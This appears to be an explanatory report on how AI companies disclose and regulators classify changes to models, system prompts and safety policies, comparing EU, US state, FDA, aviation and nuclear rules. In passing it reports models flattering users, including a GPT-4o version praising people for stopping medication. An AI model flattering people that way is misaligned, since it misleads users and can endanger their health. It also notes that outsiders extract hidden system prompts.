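| 12 May 2025 | GPT-4o's instructions for making images | At the time |
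| 6 June 2025 | Length of o4-mini's replies | When it withdrew the change |
| 7 June 2025 | ChatGPT's speaking voice | At the time |
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant's replies to people in distress | At the time |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality | At the time |
| 4 February 2026 | How long GPT-5.2 Thinking thinks | Up to 25 days later |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant's tone | At the time |
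| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant's use of teasers | At the time |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant's style | At the time |
| 29 October 2026 | GPT-6's length and flattery | At the time |

OpenAI's disclosure has improved. The company now announces changes as small as a verbal habit, such as GPT-5.3 Instant's tendency to end replies with lines like "You'll never believe…".

But OpenAI broke the promise within five weeks. On 6 June 2025 it wrote that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini because its monitoring tools had detected more flagged content. It had deployed that version less than a week earlier without mentioning it in the notes.

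On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for the Light and Standard settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. It also shortened the Extended setting by accident. OpenAI first mentioned these changes in its model release notes on 4 February, when it restored the Extended setting. By then, users who had chosen Extended to get more thinking time had been getting less than before for over three weeks. Anthropic, by contrast, told users in a dialog box when it lowered Claude Code's default effort in March 2026.

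OpenAI has mostly dropped the second half of the promise. Only one of the ten entries, about the speaking voice, has a section on known limitations, which lists occasional sounds resembling adverts or background music. Three days later, a note on a new model, o3-pro, also had such a section, but later notes have none. None of the ten entries gives a test score.

In its entry of 29 October 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was updating GPT-6 to be more concise and "reduce overly flattering language". This implies that GPT-6 had been flattering people too much, 18 months after the GPT-4o episode, but OpenAI did not state in the entry how much, or whether the new version withholds deserved support. The update went to free users and people who had not signed in, while the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same. OpenAI did not mention the update in that day's entries in its *ChatGPT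 release notes*, a separate page, where it announced larger usage allowances twice.

Eight of the ten announcements were prompt, but that share doesn't measure how often OpenAI keeps its word. Both late disclosures came out because OpenAI reversed something, and the notes would not show a change that it neither announced nor reversed.

### Retirements and system cards

When a company retires a model, its users have to move to another one, which is usually a bigger change than any update to tone. In 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' final notice for GPT-4o, 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3. When it retired GPT-5.1 in March, it automatically moved existing conversations to newer models. The notices give dates and sometimes name a replacement, but they don't describe how the replacement behaves differently. In *What to expect when models change*, OpenAI warns in general terms that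 even subtle differences may affect people's work.

More detailed evidence appears in system cards, the reports in which companies describe a model's safety testing. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it publishes these for "big new launches". A company therefore publishes the least evidence about updates it expects to have small effects, which leaves readers with little information if that expectation is wrong. Products built around models have even less documentation. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that the developers of only four of 30 AI agents had published a system card for the agent itself, and that 25 of the 30 had no public internal safety results.

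Transparency in general may be getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall probably comes from changes to the questions and the list of companies, but some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. OpenAI's score dropped by 14 points, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. xAI scored 14 out of 100.

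### Published system prompts

System prompts are easier to compare than models because anyone can see which words changed between two versions. Anthropic began publishing the prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024. In *Anthropic Release Notes*, Willison (2024) welcomed the company's promise to keep the record up to date. By September 2026, the company had a page for each model, with dated entries where the prompt had changed but the model name had not.

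Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic had added a long section forbidding the model to reproduce lyrics, within days of the news that two music publishers were suing the company. It had also dropped rules meant to prevent emotional dependency, which discouraged Claude from inviting people to keep talking, and added an instruction to keep replies "focused, brief, and concise" and caveats brief.

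That last line is a good argument for publishing the prompt. A health charity that uses the Claude apps could read the new line, suspect that it would suppress corrections, as in the pharmacy example, and test the apps with questions that rest on a mistake. Without the published prompt, the charity would have had no particular reason to run that test.

However, the published prompt is only part of what the model receives. Anthropic writes that for current models it publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. The published prompts don't include those for Claude Code either, so a programmer who checked them in April 2026 would not have found the 25-word limit that was making the product worse.

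A gap like this can mislead a careful reader. The old Fable prompt allowed Claude to use a special tool to end an abusive conversation after one warning. The new prompt doesn't mention the tool, but Anthropic may not have removed it. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, the model described detailed rules and attributed them to a separate block of instructions. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, though this one fits what Anthropic says about unpublished versions. The missing rules about dependency may also have moved elsewhere, or Anthropic may have trained the behaviour into the model or abandoned the rules.

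xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, after the unauthorised edit of May 2025. The record failed its first serious test. In July, xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts partly on an instruction that told the bot it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this line does not appear anywhere in the published history. xAI updated the repository by hand, and Willison suggested that it should instead update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. That would be a clear improvement, since a record that depends on someone remembering to copy the text is least reliable when something has gone wrong.

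OpenAI and Google published no system prompts for their leading models as of November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025). OpenAI's note of 22 January 2026 announces a "Personality System Prompt Update" and describes the intended result in one sentence but does not include the prompt's text. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through the API, with only "speak french" as the system prompt. The model gave the correct date, in French, which suggests that OpenAI was adding instructions that customers could not see, even when they wrote their own system prompts.

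### Descriptions of intended behaviour

Some companies also publish a document that sets out how their models should behave. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, compares them in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Together with the record on prompts, the position at four companies is roughly this:

| | System prompts | Document on intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
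| OpenAI | None public | Model Spec, in dated versions since May 2024 |
| Anthropic | One version of the core prompt for its apps | Constitution of May 2023, replaced in January 2026 |
| Google | None public | Nothing detailed |
| xAI | Public since May 2025, with gaps | Nothing detailed |

By the end of October 2026 OpenAI had published at least eight versions of the Model Spec, and it describes many of its edits as clarifications. In September 2025 it announced a revision focused on "strengthening clarity and guardrails". One of the edits put OpenAI's own top rules above system messages, when the two had previously had equal authority. This was more than a clarification, because it changed which instruction the model should follow when the two conflict, but readers could learn of the change from the announcement, which stated it plainly.

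The notes for August 2026 are less helpful. OpenAI wrote that the new version "clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises" and makes "a few other small changes". Anyone who runs a medical assistant would want to know whether the assistant will now correct such premises more or less often, but would have to compare the two versions to find out. They can do this because the old versions are still public, while customers of Google or xAI have no detailed document to compare.

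### How OpenAI dropped its ban on military use

Companies also publish policies that tell customers what they may do with a model. On 10 January 2024 OpenAI rewrote its usage policy, and two days later The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) compared the old and new wording:

| Before 10 January 2024 | After |
|---|---|
| No "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare" | Don't "use our service to harm yourself or others", for example to "develop or use weapons" |

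OpenAI recorded the policy rewrite in its changelog and gave the aim as "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", according to Gadgetblog's *OpenAI’s policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*. The entry did not mention the military. Palazzolo writes in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the change went mostly unnoticed until The Intercept reported it.

The old policy prohibited using ChatGPT for "military and warfare", which seemed to rule out even an army clerk's routine paperwork, though some American personnel apparently already used it for that. The new wording was shorter and easier to remember, but it also appeared to allow such paperwork, since filling in forms neither harms anyone nor develops a weapon.

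OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that people could easily apply. He declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. In a later email, he said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The company told Army Technology that it "was not clear" whether the old policy allowed such projects.

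This explanation is reasonable, but it supports the critics' point. If people could reasonably disagree about whether the old ban covered defensive software, OpenAI settled the question by allowing it, so the edit fails Representative Berman's test for a technical change. The old ban left hardly any doubt about the clerk's paperwork.

The critics disagreed somewhat about what the edit would do. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, thought the new policy put legality above safety, because much military activity is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought it would let OpenAI support military operations as long as the company avoided weapons, narrowly defined. The practical effect is hard to establish because in 2023 OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the old ban. The Future of Life Institute reports that by 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all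 moved from banning military applications to seeking defence partnerships. The new wording did not cause this shift by itself, but it gave early warning to anyone who noticed it in January 2024.

### How Anthropic loosened its safety policy

A safety framework is a company's own policy on what it will do as its models become more dangerous. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic has loosened its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, at least twice.

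In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its security standard must protect model weights from. It listed and explained the change in a public record of updates, which is more than most companies do. Critics still could not tell how many employees the narrower standard covered or what had prompted the change. They also worried about the timing, because a company that relaxes a requirement just before it applies may be changing the rule to suit the product. The date and new wording in a change record can raise this suspicion, but they are not enough to confirm it or rule it out.

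The February 2026 revision was much larger. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough, and numbered the new version 3.0.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided similar pledges, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers wrote that these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. This is a good reason to discount the institute's grades, which rely heavily on judgement. It is less of a reason to doubt the finding about pledges, since anyone can check whether a pledge is still in the text.

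The main argument for dropping the pledge is that one company's pause would achieve little if less careful rivals carried on. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they would support a pause under suitable conditions, but the institute points out that each would require competitors to stop at the same time. Defenders of the revision add that they always expected to improve on the first version. They argue that treating every loosening as dishonourable discourages companies from admitting that a rule isn't working, and that it would be better to judge each change on its merits.

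That is fair advice to critics, but it leaves outsiders in a weak position. They usually can't tell whether a company has learned that a rule was bad or merely found it inconvenient, because the new text would look the same either way. Announcing the change doesn't solve this, but it lets people argue about whether the change was justified. After February 2026, people argued about whether Anthropic should have dropped the pledge, whereas in January 2024 they first had to find out that OpenAI's ban was gone.

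### People who track the edits

Several projects now track changes to these documents. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, monitors the large AI companies and reports changes to their policies in a section of its site called Watchtower. With such trackers, readers don't have to rely on a company's own description of an edit, as long as someone saved the old version.

Outsiders who track policy pages still have to decide which edits matter. On 24 May 2026, OpenAI removed three sentences about safety testing and feedback from a public page on its safety standards and modified three others. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026) recorded the edit and graded its severity "Low" and its direction "Neutral". That may well be right, since a company can shorten a web page without changing how it tests anything. But the grade is based on the wording, and an outsider cannot tell from a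 deleted sentence about testing whether the testing stopped too.

The opposite approach is to ignore the documents and track what the models do. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that repeatedly asks models about more than 400 social issues and records which ones they refuse to discuss. The paper reports that, in tests on GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek and OpenAI's moderation filter, the system could detect unannounced changes in company policy. This covers a weakness of the text trackers, but only for refusals. The system would not detect that a model had begun to answer the same questions less accurately.

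### The case against full records

A full change record would list every edit to a system's prompts, settings and policies, with the old and new text, and describe every retraining. Companies have three main reasons not to publish one.

One reason to withhold change records is that attackers read them too. Bansal argues in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* that if a company deletes a safety instruction or rewords a refusal rule, the record shows people who want to misuse the model where to try first. This is a strong reason to keep the exact rules of a cybersecurity filter private. It is weaker for ordinary prompts, because outsiders often extract these anyway. VentureBeat's *Anthropic releases AI model system prompts, winning praise for transparency* describes uncovering them as something of a hobby. If attackers can get a prompt that ordinary customers can't see, keeping it secret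 mostly hurts the customers.

Companies also withhold details to protect trade secrets. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* (2024) reports that people in the industry often think of prompts as the "secret sauce" behind a chatbot. But Anthropic has published a version of its own for more than two years and remains one of the leading companies, so keeping prompts secret can't be all that important. The argument for secrecy is stronger for training, because a rival could learn a lot from the exact weight OpenAI gives to each reward signal. Still, OpenAI could have told users in April 2025, without revealing the weight, that it was now training on their thumbs-up clicks, and people who study sycophancy would have known what to look for.

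The volume of release notes seems to be the hardest problem to avoid. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published 16 entries in its ChatGPT release notes, on subjects from meeting notes to code reviews. Readers would easily miss a warning about changed behaviour among them. Splitting the notes over several pages helps people who know which page to read, but the GPT-6 flattery update shows how others can miss information.

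A company could publish the full record for specialists and a short list of changes in behaviour for everyone else. Willison has built something similar for Claude's prompts. A program checks Anthropic's pages once a day, shows each edit word by word and has an OpenAI model summarise the interesting ones. He chose an OpenAI model because text from Claude's own prompt might influence Claude's summary. His instructions tell the model to skip "rewordings that do not change meaning", so it has to judge which rewordings those are, as Durant did with the Revised Statutes. If it gets one wrong, readers can still check the full comparison.

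## How laws, regulators and company frameworks classify changes

When the law requires a review before a product goes on sale, regulators also need a rule for which later changes require a new review. Reviewing every change would lead companies to delay even useful repairs, but if companies could call any change minor, the product in use would soon differ from the one that was reviewed.

Some existing rules classify a change by the computing power used to make it, and some by whether the product's purpose has changed. Most classify it by its effect, which someone has to predict or measure. None of the rules below uses the length of the edit, although that is what people notice first when they compare two versions of a prompt.

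### The EU's test for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as medical devices. They must first carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. After a "substantial modification", the law treats the system as new and the provider must assess it again.

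According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a change is substantial under the Act if the provider had "not foreseen or planned" it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. CERRE is a regulation think tank, and its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among those that supported the paper's series or gave input.

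CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial. CERRE treats three harder cases as open questions. In the first, the retailer retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications, which could slightly shift its accuracy for different demographic groups. In the second, the retailer lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu. In the third, the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

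CERRE suggests that regulators list the kinds of change that can matter, including "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities". The line "Be brief" in the pharmacy assistant's prompt would not fit that description because it removed a useful behaviour, but it would meet another of CERRE's proposed criteria, a significant effect on performance.

The words "foreseen or planned" give providers some control over which changes count as substantial. A provider that describes its system broadly in the first assessment can make more changes later without a new one, but it has to assess everything the description covers. Similarly, under *Recital 128* of the Act, changes that occur as a system keeps learning after release are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start.

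The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not "testing in real-world conditions". CERRE finds it unclear how this applies to A/B tests like the one in which some ChatGPT users received the flattering version of GPT-4o early.

That update would not have needed a new assessment under this test anyway, because a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system and so has no conformity assessment to compare the new version with. No one has to apply the test yet, either. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, is in force. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, as Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*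 explains. In June 2026 the Commission was still working on its guidelines for substantial modifications.

### One third of the original compute

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than one third of the compute (total number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original.

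A company often doesn't know that total. Freshfields says it then uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose systemic risks (large-scale risks that come with the most capable models) and a third of 10²³ for other models. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

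A harmful change can fall far below the threshold of one-third of the original training compute. Qi and colleagues found that a single pass of fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, which has roughly five million tokens, weakened the safety of Llama-2-7b. Meta trained that model on about two trillion tokens. For the same model, compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the threshold would be near 670 billion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many as Alpaca has.

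The Commission's threshold determines who has to produce documentation. It is easy to apply before training starts, and without it, thousands of small firms that adapt open models might have to act as model providers. But it was never meant to certify that smaller changes are safe, so a firm would be making a serious mistake if it assumed that any change below the threshold was minor.

The threshold does not apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), any further training by that developer is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. OpenAI could therefore retrain GPT-4o any number of times, and it would still count as the same model for this purpose.

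### Model reports under the EU Code of Practice

Developers of the most capable models have continuing duties instead, and most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the Code's safety chapter, covers only models with systemic risk. Before releasing such a model, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe this justification has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples of changes that could undermine it include further post-training, access to new tools and more compute for each answer. If the developer changes the model deliberately,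 it must finish updating the report before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

This is a better test than a compute threshold because it checks whether the reasons for approving the model still hold, so a small change can trigger it and a large one may not. It is weaker for ordinary users because the only risks developers must always assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Failing to correct a customer's mistake about antibiotics would not normally undermine the justification for approval on any of these risks.

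### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and fine-tuning counts toward that total. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they determine when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The law does not define "substantially modified". Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports, but they do not have to explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

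The omission looks deliberate, or at least avoidable, because an earlier California law includes a definition. That law requires developers to document the training data for each generative AI system and each substantial modification to it. It defines a substantial modification as an update that "materially changes its functionality or performance", including through retraining or fine-tuning. OpenAI's April 2025 update was surely substantial by that standard.

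Leaving developers to define a substantial modification is defensible, because legislators would have had to write a definition in 2025 for models that did not exist yet, and a published criterion at least gives outsiders a standard to hold the developer to. But a developer can choose a criterion that few of its updates will meet. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduces the document that the company uses to comply. The announcement lists the risks covered and describes the tiers for evaluating capabilities, but does not mention how Anthropic decides that a model is substantially modified.

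Even when a change counts, the report may contain little about behaviour. All frontier developers must list the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A report on OpenAI's overly flattering version of GPT-4o could have met all these requirements without mentioning the flattery.

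New York's RAISE Act now requires a transparency report in nearly the same circumstances as California's law. The original version didn't require one, and legislators adopted the requirement from California when they amended the act, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so developers are still preparing for it as of December 2026.

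### When companies retest their own models

Companies' safety frameworks also define when a changed model needs new tests. They used to rely mostly on compute and time. Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after a sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress.

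A time limit is crude, but it applies whether or not anyone recognises a change as important. The right interval is hard to choose. Anthropic's first limit was three months, and in 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. According to Anthropic (2026), it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests.

Newer triggers depend more on capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was rewritten in February and reached version 3.4 in July. Under version 3.0, if a model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last risk report, Anthropic must publish a discussion of how this affects the risks, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an unofficial summary. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a further assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs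 materially better.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if those changes mean the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. The problem with the first trigger is that a company has to test an update before it can know whether the increase is unexpectedly large.

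All three frameworks focus on models becoming more capable, which is sensible for the extreme risks they are meant to address, such as help with biological weapons. But in most of the incidents in the earlier sections, the model flattered people, lost its earlier reasoning or wrote worse code, and none of these changes made it more capable.

Capability is also becoming harder to judge. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

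### Medical software, aircraft and nuclear plants

Some regulators have had to decide which product changes need review for decades. In the United States, the maker of a medical device cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must normally make a new submission before a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness" of the device. This rule works badly for AI software because its makers may want to retrain it every few months.

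Congress created predetermined change control plans for medical devices in 2022. The manufacturer submits a plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorised it, changes that follow the plan need no new submission. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a plan has three parts: a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, a protocol for making them, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, retraining, performance tests and release.

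Suppose a company makes software that finds lung nodules on scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new hospitals, provided that the new version still finds at least 94% of nodules in a fixed test set. If the new version finds only 92%, the company cannot release it under the plan, however small the retraining was. The company and the FDA agree on the limit before either knows the result, so nobody can adjust it to suit a version the company has already decided to release.

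Such a plan covers only one product, which can be too narrow. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses the score to set its alarms on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it on newer patients under an approved plan, and its accuracy improves. But the same score now corresponds to a slightly different level of risk, so the second system may miss patients whose condition is getting worse, even though its maker has made no change to classify.

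US aviation rules use a shorter test. Under 14 CFR 21.93, a minor change to an aircraft's design has "no appreciable effect on the weight, balance, structural strength, reliability" or other characteristics that affect airworthiness, and nearly every other change is major. The manufacturer can make a minor change under a procedure accepted by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) without first sending it supporting data. For a major change, the manufacturer must show that the design still meets the safety rules. The size of the part is irrelevant, which is sensible because a slightly weaker bolt can affect airworthiness more than a new cabin.

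The nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.59, is the most detailed of the three. It allows the operator of a US nuclear plant to make a change without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) unless the change alters the plant's technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria. Several criteria cover "more than a minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or malfunction analysed in the plant's safety report. Others cover new types of accident and changes to safety limits. The last covers a "departure from a method of evaluation" that the safety report relied on.

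An operator could make a risky change look harmless by switching to a more forgiving calculation. Under the last criterion of the nuclear rule, the switch itself can require approval. The other rules mostly do not cover such switches.

### The San Onofre steam generators

The nuclear rule did not prevent an expensive failure at San Onofre, a plant on the California coast. In each of its two working reactors, hot water from the core flowed through thousands of thin metal tubes inside steam generators and boiled the water around them. The tubes also kept the radioactive water from the core away from the rest of the plant.

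The operator, Southern California Edison, ordered new generators from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and treated them as like-for-like replacements. It concluded that their design did not need the NRC's prior approval, though it got approval for some related changes to the technical specifications.

The new generators did the same job and fitted in the same space as the old ones, but they differed inside. Each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, and the tubes were made from a different alloy. The designers had removed a central support column to make room for more tubes and had changed the parts that held the tubes in place. An Edison executive had written to Mitsubishi in 2004 that the old and new generators would be similar in many respects but "aren't like-for-like replacements".

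The second reactor restarted with its new generators in February 2011. On 31 January 2012, a tube leaked and Edison shut the reactor down. Inspectors found that tubes had been vibrating and rubbing against each other, and eight of them failed pressure tests. Edison never restarted either reactor and announced in June 2013 that it would close the plant.

The NRC's inspection team reported in July 2012 that Mitsubishi's computer model, which was used to predict safe operation, had badly underestimated the speed of the steam and water around the tubes. The team also found that Edison had given the agency all the information that existing regulations required. The generators failed even though Edison had largely followed the procedure for classifying the change.

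NRC inspectors looked at Edison's evaluation in 2009 and accepted it. In 2014 the NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, concluded that the inspectors had missed an opportunity to find weaknesses in it.

A full review might not have caught the vibration. The NRC's engineers would probably have started from Mitsubishi's calculations and might have believed them too. A review would have given the engineers a reason to look closely at the changed parts, but critics of the plant often claim more than that.

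The wish to avoid a review may also have affected the design. According to Mitsubishi's analysis of the causes, its engineers considered changes that would have made conditions around the tubes less severe. They rejected these changes for several reasons, including that they might have made the generators harder to justify under 10 CFR 50.59. If that concern influenced the decision, the rule discouraged a change that could have made the plant safer. A company that faces a long review for retraining a model but none for editing its prompt has a similar incentive to edit the prompt instead.

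### Two changes put through the tests

The pharmacy assistant example shows where these tests give different results. In the first case, the chain adds "Be brief" to the prompt. In the second, it leaves the prompt unchanged and fine-tunes the model on 5,000 short replies that customers liked. Suppose each change does the same harm as before, so the assistant corrects 74 of the 100 mistaken questions instead of 90.

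Some of the rules would not actually apply to a pharmacy chain. For the rules on model developers, this section assumes that the developer made the same two changes to its own chat app. For the others, it assumes that the assistant is a regulated product and that the wording of the aviation and nuclear rules covers it.

| Test | What it measures | "Be brief" | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold for modified models | Compute | No training, so no | Far too small |
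| EU high-risk rule, second part | Purpose | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| EU high-risk rule, first part | Effect on compliance | Yes, if accuracy falls short and nobody planned the edit | The same, but more likely to be in the original plan |
| EU Code of Practice | Effect on the case for accepting systemic risk | Almost certainly no | Almost certainly no |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Left to the developer | Probably no, since the model is the same | Depends on the developer's criteria |
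| Company frameworks | Mostly capability | No | No |
| FDA change control plan | Measured effect | Needs a separate decision if the plan omits prompt edits | Fails if the plan's tests include mistaken questions |
| Aviation rule | Predicted effect | Depends on the evidence | Depends on the evidence |
| Nuclear rule | Predicted effect and method | Depends on the evidence and the method | Depends on the evidence and the method |

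The two changes do equal harm, but several of the tests treat them differently. The rules in California and New York refer to a modified model, so a developer can reasonably argue that they don't cover a prompt edit. A change control plan for AI software is likely to cover retraining, the usual reason for having one, but may leave out the prompt. A law that covered only changed weights would also have missed Claude Code's word limits.

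The same edit can be classified in three ways under the same rule, depending on the evidence a team gathers. A team that reads twenty replies and likes them would predict no appreciable effect and call the change minor. A team that runs all 500 questions would see the total score fall by about three points and could argue either way. A team that looks separately at the mistaken questions could hardly call it minor.

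The nuclear rule gives the first team less freedom. If the original approval rested on the 500-question test, judging the new version from twenty replies would depart from the method of evaluation. The team would need approval for that even if it expected no harm.

A measured limit helps only if it covers the right questions. Both changes would pass if the change control plan allowed the total score to fall by up to five points, and both would fail if the limit were two points. A separate limit for mistaken questions would catch both changes in either case, but someone would have to think of it when writing the plan. The assistant's makers could have thought of it, since false reassurance is an obvious way for a medical chatbot to do harm. It seems less likely that anyone would have written a limit for Grok's views on South Africa.

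### Who decides, and who checks

In nearly all of these regimes, the organisation that wants to make the change also classifies it.

| Rule | Who classifies the change | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rule | The provider, or whoever modifies the system | National authorities, and for some products an outside assessment body |
| EU compute threshold | The company that modifies the model | The Commission |
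| EU Code of Practice | The model's developer | The AI Office, which receives the reports |
| SB 53 | The developer, by its own criteria | California's Attorney General |
| RAISE Act | The developer | New York's Attorney General and a new state office |
| FDA change control plan | The manufacturer, within the plan | The FDA, which authorises the plan and can inspect |
| Aviation rule | The manufacturer, by an accepted procedure | The FAA |
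| Nuclear rule | The plant's operator | NRC inspectors, who read a sample of the evaluations |

Letting makers classify their own changes is hard to avoid, because regulators could not review every new line in every prompt and makers know their systems best. As a result, checks mostly happen afterwards and depend on what the maker wrote down. A nuclear operator has to keep a written evaluation of why a change needs no approval and send the NRC a summary at least every two years, so inspectors could review Edison's reasoning after the leak. SB 53 does not require a developer to record why it decided that a particular update was not a substantial modification.

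Penalties under SB 53 reach $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though publicity might be a stronger deterrent. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Most of the misjudgements in the earlier sections seem to have been sincere, so a similar mistake about catastrophic risk might well be lawful.

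Some companies have added their own checks. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the trust must also approve the report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on how much Anthropic adds to existing risk. An outside review is compulsory only if the model is "highly capable" and the published report is significantly redacted. GovAI calls the first condition a very high bar. These checks apply to reports about extreme risks. Anthropic's postmortem on Claude Code mentions no such review of the changes it describes.

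According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer must assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A developer could have its product team propose how to classify a change and its assurance staff confirm it, so that the people who want the change don't decide alone. This would help most with changes that a team has a reason to play down, such as one that is already late.

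New York may be the first place to officially define "substantially modified" for frontier models. The office that will administer the RAISE Act, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can adopt rules to implement it, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The office could, for instance, adopt the wording of California's training-data law, so that a material change in performance would trigger the reporting requirement. Developers would then have to measure performance before and after an update to know whether they had to publish a report.

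## Which review procedures catch changes in behaviour

The most direct way to measure an update's effect is a paired test, in which a company sends the same questions to the old and new versions and counts how many answers change in each direction. Such tests catch some real changes. Before Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort, its tests correctly showed some loss of quality. But for weeks, its tests also found no problem with the 25-word limit, and a version of GPT-4o that praised people for stopping their medication passed OpenAI's tests. A paired test can miss a change if it has too few questions or the wrong ones.

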